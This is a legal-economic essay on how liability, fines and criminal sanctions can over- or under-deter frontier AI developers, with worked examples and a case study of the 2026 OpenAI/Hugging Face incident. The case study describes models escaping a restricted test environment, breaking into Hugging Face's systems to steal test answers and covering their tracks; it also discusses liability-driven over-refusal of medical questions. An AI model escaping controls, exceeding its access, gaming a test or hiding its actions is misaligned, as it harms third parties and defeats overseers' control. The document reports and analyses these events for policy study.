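# Overdeterrence of safe AI development by sanctions and liability

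## What overdeterrence means and which sanctions AI developers face

Overdeterrence occurs when the threat of a sanction stops conduct that would leave society better off, or forces precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Underdeterrence occurs when sanctions are so small or so rare that a firm skips precautions worth their cost. Both terms come from the economic analysis of law, which treats a sanction roughly as a price. Sanctions deter because a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid causing it. The strength of that reason depends on the expected sanction, which is the sanction's size multiplied by the probability that the firm incurs it. A one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine therefore deters about as much as a certain fine of $10 million.

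In AI policy, the terms apply mainly to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose an extra month of testing before a release would cost $20 million, including the value that users lose by waiting. If the month lowers the expected harm by $50 million, the company should wait, and a sanction too weak to make it wait underdeters. If the month lowers the expected harm by only $5 million, a sanction that makes the company wait overdeters. In practice, most of these figures are unavailable. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from the gravest dangers of frontier models, or of how much a given test reduces it, so people who agree on the definitions can still disagree about whether a particular fine is too harsh or too weak.

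### Negligence, strict liability and the truck driver

Much of the law that could make a developer pay for harm is tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for injury. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference between care level and activity level with a truck driver going to the grocery store. The care level is the driver's speed and attention to the road, and the activity level is the number of miles driven. Suppose the driver takes a much longer route because it is prettier, which exposes more pedestrians to danger. If the truck hits one of them despite careful driving, a negligence claim will almost certainly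 fail, because few judges would let a jury treat the choice of a scenic route as careless. Under strict liability the driver would have to pay, so a rational driver would take the longer route only when the pleasure was worth more than the added risk to other people.

For a frontier developer, care includes testing, safeguards and monitoring, while activity means how many models it trains or releases. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, argues that a developer cannot be held liable in negligence for deciding to release a model whose failures nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could name no precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can treat the release itself as careless, much as a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone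 to take.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can overdeter because a developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the good. For example, a chatbot that helps people with medical questions might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis to a patient who then dies. If the developer must pay in every such case, regardless of fault, it has a strong reason to stop the chatbot from answering medical questions, even if the answers save more patients than they harm. Negligence gives courts more room to spare a careful developer, though he concedes that litigation costs and judicial mistakes can make it overdeter as well.

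### Too cautious about releases, too incurious about risks

The disabled medical chatbot is an example of excessive caution, in which a developer delays or abandons a useful release or adds precautions that do little good. Sanctions can also reduce safety research, the work of finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of AI models. A developer may run fewer tests, keep less detailed records of them and disclose less of what it finds.

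A test that reveals a danger also creates evidence that the developer knew of it, which plaintiffs can use to seek punitive damages on top of compensation. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly after a chatbot encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of rushing the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. Such allegations may well make companies more careful, but they may also lead them to keep fewer records of internal objections. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on these companies to discover them.

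One company can have both problems at once. Fear of lawsuits could lead it to withhold a mental-health feature and to avoid testing how its existing chatbot responds to suicidal users. It would then look too cautious about releases but reckless about testing. Cutting damages across the board might persuade the company to release the feature, but it would also weaken the reasons for care, and the company would still avoid the tests as long as a jury could see a bad result. Legal protection for test results might persuade it to run the tests but not to release the feature.

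Even a small sanction can discourage research. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a rule under which only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, with no minimum standard for the assessment. A company subject to that rule gains by assessing less rigorously or not at all. The rule is badly targeted, and it may eventually *under*deter the danger itself, because a model goes into use with a flaw that nobody looked for.

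### The sanctions

The same harm can lead to several kinds of sanction, sought by different parties. Private plaintiffs have brought tort suits, many of them against OpenAI over suicides or homicides. State attorneys general have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims, and sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land (2026) reported. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

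| Sanction | Who imposes it | What triggers it | What it costs | Has a frontier developer suffered it? (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | A civil court, when an injured party sues | Negligence, or harm alone under strict liability | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Suits pending against OpenAI over deaths |
| Fines and civil penalties | Usually a court, at a state attorney general's request | Breach of consumer-protection law or a similar statute | A sum per violation, often with surrender of profits and an order to change practices | Several states are suing OpenAI |
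| Criminal conviction | A criminal court | An offence that the law attributes to the company | A fine and public condemnation | Not over a model's conduct |
| Corporate probation | The sentencing court | A conviction | Court supervision, often with a compulsory compliance programme | Not over a model's conduct |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Government agencies | A conviction, or other doubts about the company's fitness | Public revenue | Not over harm done by a model |
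| Reputational loss | Customers, staff, investors and partners | News of harm or misconduct | Lost sales, recruits and funding | Heavy criticism of OpenAI in 2026; size of the loss unknown |

The money courts can award is only part of the deterrent. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work that found that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more effectively than the money they could lose. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that damages move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the company and can support an order to withdraw a model. He also warns that convicting careful laboratories alongside negligent ones would deter work that society wants, so he would acquit a company that proves it took reasonable precautions.

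### The Hugging Face incident

A security breach in the summer of 2026 put nearly all of these sanctions under discussion at once. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose AI was responsible, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

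On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some of the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They escaped this environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date the escape to around 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July. They call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems entirely on their own.

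Accounts differ on how soon OpenAI could have known that it had lost control. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. By its own account, OpenAI had an earlier warning when an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the significance of this did not reach the people who handled a related security problem in early July.

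OpenAI then tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" and paused some training, before any court had ruled on its conduct. Whether the pause was too cautious depends on whether the danger it removed justified the slower research. Other developers soon disclosed intrusions by their own models, and a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, as City & State PA (2026) reported.

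#### Who was liable

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not sue OpenAI but worked with it on the repairs. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that he saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The outcome of a suit would have been uncertain anyway. Ramakrishnan urges courts to expand the duty of care so that victims can recover for economic injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, which suggests that present law does not plainly cover such losses.

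Criminal law fits no better. A person who did what the models did would have committed a series of offences, but an AI system is not a legal person, and convicting a company usually requires showing that a human being had a guilty mind. Slabe concludes that no offence squarely covers the conduct. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), writing for the law firm Ballard Spahr in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more room for prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on hacking. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and *recklessly* causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and even a restricted link to the outside. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across a network and did damage without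 further direction from him.

This provision is hard to apply here because it covers reckless damage only when the access was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any access to Hugging Face. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help to defeat a charge of recklessness, so fear of liability gives companies a reason to keep more records of these decisions.

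#### Whether anyone had to report it

No federal law required OpenAI to report the incident. Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Only California's was in force in July 2026, but all three define the term identically, and Arnold and Llerena examined each part of the definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the incident had caused no such harm.

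The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On the facts public in July, Arnold and Llerena thought there was arguably deception, because the models had escaped their restrictions and sought stolen answers, but they could not tell whether the models had tried to hide this. They thought the testing condition was also arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and apparently had not considered an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the incident injured no one and did limited financial harm. Their overall answer to whether the statutes required a report was "arguably no".

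Facts that emerged in August strengthen part of the case for a duty to report. By then Slabe could describe the models as having tried to cover their tracks, which makes deception easier to show. The catastrophic-risk element remains doubtful, though a regulator could point out that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the test as much as to its result. They argue that a developer must settle contested questions about deception and risk before it knows whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to gather the information that would settle them. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

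The EU AI Act comes closer to a general reporting duty. It requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the scope of that duty as legally uncertain.

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November under its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it through unsafe testing, and cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. It wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.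 OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

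## How a sanction becomes too large or too small

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. Whether such a penalty is too large or too small depends on how much harm a violation does and how often violators escape punishment. Under the usual benchmark, a sanction should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a punishment should be larger when it is less certain, and the economist Gary Becker later built a general theory of punishment on similar foundations. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) showed that if convictions were certain and cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm that one more offence does to everybody else. If convictions cost money, the offender should pay for that as well. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm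 and has a 25% chance of detection. The right fine is $4,000, because the offender then expects to pay $1,000 and goes ahead only if the act is worth more than that. A higher fine would also prevent some acts whose gains exceed the harm.

### One release and four levels of safeguards

A hypothetical developer would earn $20 million from releasing a model. An accident with the model would cost other people $500 million. The developer can spend nothing on safeguards or buy a package for $4 million, $7 million or $12 million. The more it spends, the lower the risk of an accident.

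| Spending on safeguards | Accident risk | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if it always pays $1.5 billion after an accident | Developer's cost if it can pay only $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | $20m | $20m | $60m | $6m |
| $4m | 2% | $10m | $14m | $34m | $7m |
| $7m | 1.2% | $6m | $13m | $25m | $8.8m |
| $12m | 0.8% | $4m | $16m | $24m | $13.2m |

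The $7 million package has the lowest total cost, $13 million. It costs $3 million more than the $4 million package and prevents another $4 million of expected harm. Moving up to the $12 million package would cost another $5 million and prevent only $2 million more. Releasing the model with the $7 million package leaves society $7 million better off. A developer that has to pay $500 million after every accident bears these same total costs, so it buys the $7 million package and releases the model.

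Suppose every accident leads to a sanction of three times the harm, or $1.5 billion. Safeguards and expected sanctions together then cost the developer $24 million with the $12 million package and $25 million with the $7 million package, so it prefers the $12 million package. But $24 million is more than the release would earn, so the developer abandons the release, and society loses the $7 million it would have gained from it.

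If the sanction rises too far above $500 million, the developer gives up the release before it would buy excessive safeguards. It would stick with the $7 million package up to a sanction of $1.25 billion, but the release stops being worthwhile at about $1.08 billion. Less profitable releases are lost at lower sanctions. The developer would abandon a release that would earn $14 million, and so leave society $1 million better off, once the sanction passed about $583 million. If the sanction were instead below $500 million, it could fall to $375 million before the developer switched to the $4 million package. Real precautions come in finer steps than these packages, so smaller errors in the sanction would change which precautions a developer takes.

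A sanction of three times the harm is the right size, however, if only one accident in three leads to a sanction. The developer then expects to pay $500 million per accident, which equals the harm. If the sanction equaled the harm and still followed only one accident in three, the developer would expect to pay about $167 million per accident and would buy no safeguards.

Punitive damages are one way to multiply a sanction. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The traditional legal test is whether the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. The law professor Calandrillo (2012) objects to that test because a defendant that has escaped liability before should pay extra even if its conduct was not outrageous, and because an enormous award based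 only on moral outrage can overdeter.

AI harms probably differ a good deal in how often they lead to a sanction. Hugging Face could not tell whose models had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward, whereas the family of someone who died after long conversations with a chatbot often knows whom to sue. The family may still fail to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which makes a sanction less likely. If courts tripled damages in both kinds of case, the amount might be right for break-ins by AI agents but much too high for deaths linked to chatbots.

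Becker's theory also implies that the state can save money on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, since this can keep the expected sanction the same. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe, and no offender can pay more than it owns. Polinsky and Shavell add that the best policy usually leaves some underdeterrence, because detecting the last few offenders costs more than it saves. Some harmful releases would therefore go ahead even under well-designed sanctions.

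### Negligence and uncertain standards

The calculations so far assume strict liability. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and a court treats the $7 million package as reasonable care. A developer that buys the package owes nothing after an accident, so even a $1.5 billion sanction for negligence, imposed with certainty, gives it no reason to buy more. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that very high sanctions do not overdeter under a fault rule as long as courts make no mistakes, because a firm can avoid them by complying.

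Negligence does worse on activity levels, because a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains. With the $7 million package, that expected harm is $6 million. A release that would earn $10 million should not go ahead, since it costs society $13 million even with the best safeguards. But the developer spends only $7 million, so it releases the model. Like the truck driver on the scenic route, firms under negligence generally do too much of a dangerous activity, as Shavell showed in 1980. The error grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care, so it could be large for models whose failures nobody yet knows how to prevent.

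A developer also cannot be sure what a jury will call reasonable, so high sanctions can overdeter even under negligence. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that firms facing an uncertain standard often have a motive to take excessive precautions, because extra care lowers the chance of a mistaken finding of fault as well as the chance of an accident. Suppose that after an accident juries always blame a developer that spent $4 million or less, blame one that spent $7 million half the time, and blame one that spent $12 million one time in ten. With a $500 million sanction, the $7 million package is still the cheapest for the developer, at $10 million including the expected sanction. With a $1.5 billion sanction, that total rises to $16 million, while the total for the $12 million package is only $13.2 million. The developer now spends an extra $5 million to prevent $2 million of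 harm, because the extra spending also makes a finding of fault much less likely.

Uncertainty can also make a developer less careful. Suppose the chance of blame falls slowly as the developer spends more on safeguards, from 50% with none to 40%, 30% and 20% for the three packages. With a $500 million sanction, the developer's total expected cost is then lowest with the $4 million package. It has a fair chance of escaping blame whatever it does, and more care does little to improve that chance. Whether uncertainty leads to too much care or too little depends on how sharply juries distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and juries have little experience with frontier models.

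Courts make some mistakes regardless of how careful the developer was. If they wrongly clear 20% of careless developers and wrongly blame 10% of careful ones, the gap in expected sanctions between the two groups shrinks to 70% of what it would be if courts made no mistakes. Both kinds of mistake therefore weaken the incentive to comply, as the economist Ivan Png noted in 1986. Wrongly blaming careful developers also raises the cost of releasing anything, so the same mistakes can make a company both less careful and less willing to release a useful model. Ramakrishnan thinks judges can limit these effects by dismissing weak claims early, for example by ruling that a developer owed no duty of care in a whole category of cases. Courts have long done this in negligence cases.

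Other legal tests could penalise the precautions themselves. In US product liability law, an injured person may be able to recover damages without proving fault if the product malfunctioned, meaning it did not work as its maker evidently intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that developers usually state AI safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful output that gets through then counts as a malfunction, however good the filter. He calls this a "perfection tax". A developer that expects to pay it has less reason to add the filter.

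### Developers that cannot pay

A sanction also deters too little when it exceeds what the developer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause, and found that strict liability gives them too little reason to take care. In the example, a developer with $150 million loses all of it whether the court awards $500 million or $1.5 billion. Its expected total cost is $6 million without safeguards and $7 million with the $4 million package, so it buys no safeguards. It still expects to make $14 million from the release, even though the expected harm to other people equals what the release earns.

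In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers that cannot pay from those that escape detection. The two problems need different remedies, though earlier writers often treated them as one. Tripling the sanction corrects the incentives of a developer that pays after only one accident in three, but it has no effect on a developer that has already run out of money.

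The largest frontier developers could pay a $500 million judgment, but they could not pay for the worst accidents people fear from their models. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. The company would then have no financial reason to care whether more people died. A company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

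#### Does negligence work better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan argues that when a developer can't pay for all the damage it might cause, negligence can give it more reason to be careful than strict liability does. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything if either disaster happened, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might keep its assets by showing that it had been careful, so it has a reason to choose the safer one. The running example supports his argument for a developer with $300 million. It buys only the $4 million package under strict liability, but it buys the $7 million package under negligence because it then owes nothing if harm occurs.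 A developer with $150 million buys no safeguards under either rule.

His own more detailed example shows how limited the advantage is. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm. It can cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million. Under strict liability it would choose the $10 million safeguards. Ramakrishnan says that negligence provides a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive options. That is true of the $50 million safeguards if a court accepts them as reasonable care. But even with no safeguards, the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, a 2% chance of losing $5 billion. Fear of damages would therefore not make it spend $200 million, although that option has by far the lowest total cost to society. If the court required the $200 million safeguards, the developer would choose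 the $10 million ones instead and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

Which of the two rules produces more care also depends on whether care takes effort or money. In Shavell's model it takes effort, and negligence produces more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse when care costs money. Victims can't seize money already spent on safeguards, so a developer facing bankruptcy is partly spending at their expense. The effect is too small to change any of the choices in the running example. But testing and monitoring mostly cost a frontier developer money, which makes the case for negligence less secure.

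#### Charging for the risk before the catastrophe

One way around the problem is to penalise the dangerous act rather than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The firm may be unable to pay $10 million after a spill but able to pay $1 million for using the tank. Likewise, the developer with $150 million could pay a charge equal to the expected harm from its release, which is $20 million without safeguards and $6 million with the $7 million package. It would then buy the package, because doing so reduces the charge by $14 million. But a regulator has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, which is difficult.

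The law could instead require a developer to hold enough assets or insurance to cover the harm. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), such requirements can improve both care and decisions about whether to undertake the activity at all, but they can also shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. If the developer with $150 million had to hold $500 million and could not raise it, society would lose a release worth $7 million. Insurance helps most if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, careful and careless developers would pay the same premium, and adding safeguards would not reduce it.

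*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) favours compulsory insurance but would also charge developers for near misses, so that they pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have the money. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, in which each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

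The harm-over-probability rule applies here too. If only one such deployment in ten ends in a near miss that reaches court, a $2 billion award makes developers pay for only a tenth of the risk they create, and the award should be $20 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal works only if near misses are common. He calculates that with a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms a thousand times larger than the most that anyone could insure, but with only ten they would probably do little about the worst risks. A jury that mistakenly put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2% would award ten times too much. Courts would also have to relax the requirement of malice or recklessness and become more willing to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation.

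Competition may weaken deterrence further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes almost everything, while a catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally, whichever of them caused it. Waiting protects neither from the other's mistakes, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy. In the model, private liability restores caution once it reaches the rivals' combined loss. No company could pay that much after a catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could enforce it after an existential one. He expects it to deter anyway, because the same alignment failure could also cause a disaster that the developer survives and has to pay for. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, and Tan finds that sharing the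 prize would also slow the race.

### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

A sanction may be too large even if it equals the harm and a solvent developer is certain to pay it. The running example assumes that a release is worth only what the developer earns from it. Suppose instead that a release earns the developer $10 million and is worth another $10 million to people who pay nothing for it. The release should go ahead, because its total benefit of $20 million exceeds its total cost of $13 million. Under strict liability, the developer abandons the release because it would bear the full $13 million and earn only $10 million. Under negligence, it goes ahead because it would pay only the $7 million for safeguards.

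Negligence leads to the right decision here because the developer ignores both $6 million of remaining harm and $10 million of public benefit, and these errors offset each other. If the public benefit were less than $3 million, the release would do more harm than good, and strict liability would correctly prevent it. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how much of a model's value its developer fails to capture.

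Ramakrishnan thinks the uncaptured share is large, because foundation models are a general-purpose technology like the internet. As with the medical chatbot, he is concerned about individual answers as much as whole releases. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses dosage information for self-harm will probably make its model refuse questions about doses far too often. It might also avoid consumer chatbots and sell equally profitable services to businesses, whose users are less likely to be in a mental-health crisis. He adds that liability has probably driven socially valuable products, including vaccines, off the market before.

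The dispute with Weil goes back to 2024, when Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued in Lawfare that tort law should have an important but subsidiary role in governing frontier AI. Weil (2024) disputes the premise about benefits in *The limits of liability*, arguing that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. If customers value a model enough, they will pay a price high enough to cover the liability, and the release will go ahead. In the example, this would happen if the developer could charge for at least $3 million of the extra $10 million.

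When some of the benefits do go to others, Weil would pay the developer for them directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. A $10 million prize for the release in the example would lead the developer to make the right decision and keep its full incentive for safety. Excusing the developer from liability for some of the harm it causes would also encourage the release, but he regards that as a poorly targeted subsidy. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety measures, whereas negligence requires only established ones.

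Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for the release would not change how the model answers. A developer that has already collected its $10 million still gains by blocking every question about doses, because each answer carries some liability and earns it almost nothing. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no government is likely to run such a scheme soon. Until one does, he argues, judges should not choose a liability rule as though such a subsidy existed.

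Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan measures how much of the benefit developers capture, and the share surely varies. Weil's premise is plausible for software that businesses buy at a price reflecting its value to them, but much less plausible for a free chatbot or a model anyone can download and study without paying. Ramakrishnan's reply to the subsidy proposal is persuasive for everyday questions about medicine or code, where the harm remaining after reasonable care may well be small compared with the uncaptured benefit.

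The balance could be different for the most dangerous capabilities. Weil has proposed strict liability for abnormally dangerous ones, and Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws. But Ramakrishnan accepts that the ability to design new pathogens autonomously is plausibly abnormally dangerous. The public benefits of releasing a model with that ability would have to be very large to outweigh the remaining risk. In such a case, his argument about insolvency supports a negligence rule more strongly than his argument about lost benefits does.

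## Fines and damages

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation. A developer can owe that fine for failing to publish a safety document, even if its models have hurt nobody. If it publishes and reports what the law requires and follows its own safety plan, it owes nothing under SB 53, even after a disaster that kills thousands. Anyone seeking compensation for the deaths has to claim damages, which can be far larger than the fine.

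### Fines under the new AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 aim their main fines at large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each law requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, as National Law Review reports, so an injured person cannot sue under either statute. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can impose a much larger fine on a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties.

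| Law | What triggers a fine | Ceiling | Share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Failing to publish documents or report an incident, making materially false statements, breaking its own framework | $1m per violation | 0.02% | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar failures to publish, report or tell the truth | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 0.02% to 0.07% | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
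| Illinois, SB 315 | The same failures as in California, or skipping a required audit | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | 0.02% to 0.07% | Attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, giving false information, refusing access to a model, defying a corrective order | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 3% | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

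The American ceilings are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the third-quarter rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California's legislators cut the ceiling from $10 million, or about 80 minutes of revenue at that rate, before they passed SB 53.

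A small fine can be enough when compliance is cheap. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, and a company caught hiding its safety plans may lose customers as well as pay the fine. Reporting an incident can cost more because it can lead to lawsuits. If a developer expects a report to cost it $50 million, a $1 million fine gives it almost no reason to report, even if the state is certain to find out. Illinois's fines for skipping annual audits could be too small for the same reason. If the fine were the only consequence, a developer facing a $5 million audit would save money by skipping it and paying $1 million the first year and $3 million each year after that.

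The total also depends on how a court counts violations. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's older unfair-competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. But if a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A general consumer law may therefore expose a developer to larger penalties than the statute written for frontier AI.

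The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $138 million. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which brings the total for the first nine months to about $33 billion. A fine based on 2026 turnover could therefore reach roughly $1 billion. The Commission can also fine developers for failing to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The fine can therefore affect how carefully a company develops a model as well as what it publishes.

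Turnover measures what a company can pay but is a poor guide to the harm it might do. A rich developer could in principle face a nine-figure fine for a lapse that endangered nobody, while a start-up with little revenue would face at most €15 million for a very dangerous lapse. The Act tells the Commission to keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, so the risk of overdeterrence depends largely on how the Commission uses its discretion.

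### Damages under existing law

People who sue AI companies over injuries usually claim negligence, product liability or both. For product liability, they must prove that the product had a dangerous design, departed from its intended design or lacked an adequate warning. They must prove one of these defects even though lawyers often call product liability strict. In design cases, many courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer, practical design, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

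One of the first such cases concerned Character.AI, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). In 2025 the court let her product claim go ahead, ruling that the app could count as a product and that her claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The 2025 ruling makes similar suits easier to start, but it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the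 boy's death.

Other plaintiffs want developers to pay for what users do with a model. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a suit against xAI, whose chatbot allegedly altered photographs of a woman to make them sexually explicit. She sued only the company, not the users who wrote the prompts, for negligence and strict product liability. If she wins, developers will have a stronger reason to build filters, but some may also block many harmless requests to edit photographs.

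Break-ins by AI agents are harder to fit into existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Computer-crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out, so the suit faces the same obstacle as a federal hacking charge. In its defence, OpenAI cites the technical report it published, its slower development and a model it held back.

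Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an order could cost the company far more than any fine in the American AI statutes, because it could stop the work that its future revenue depends on.

#### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That argument was already weak. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for the wrong information it had given a passenger.

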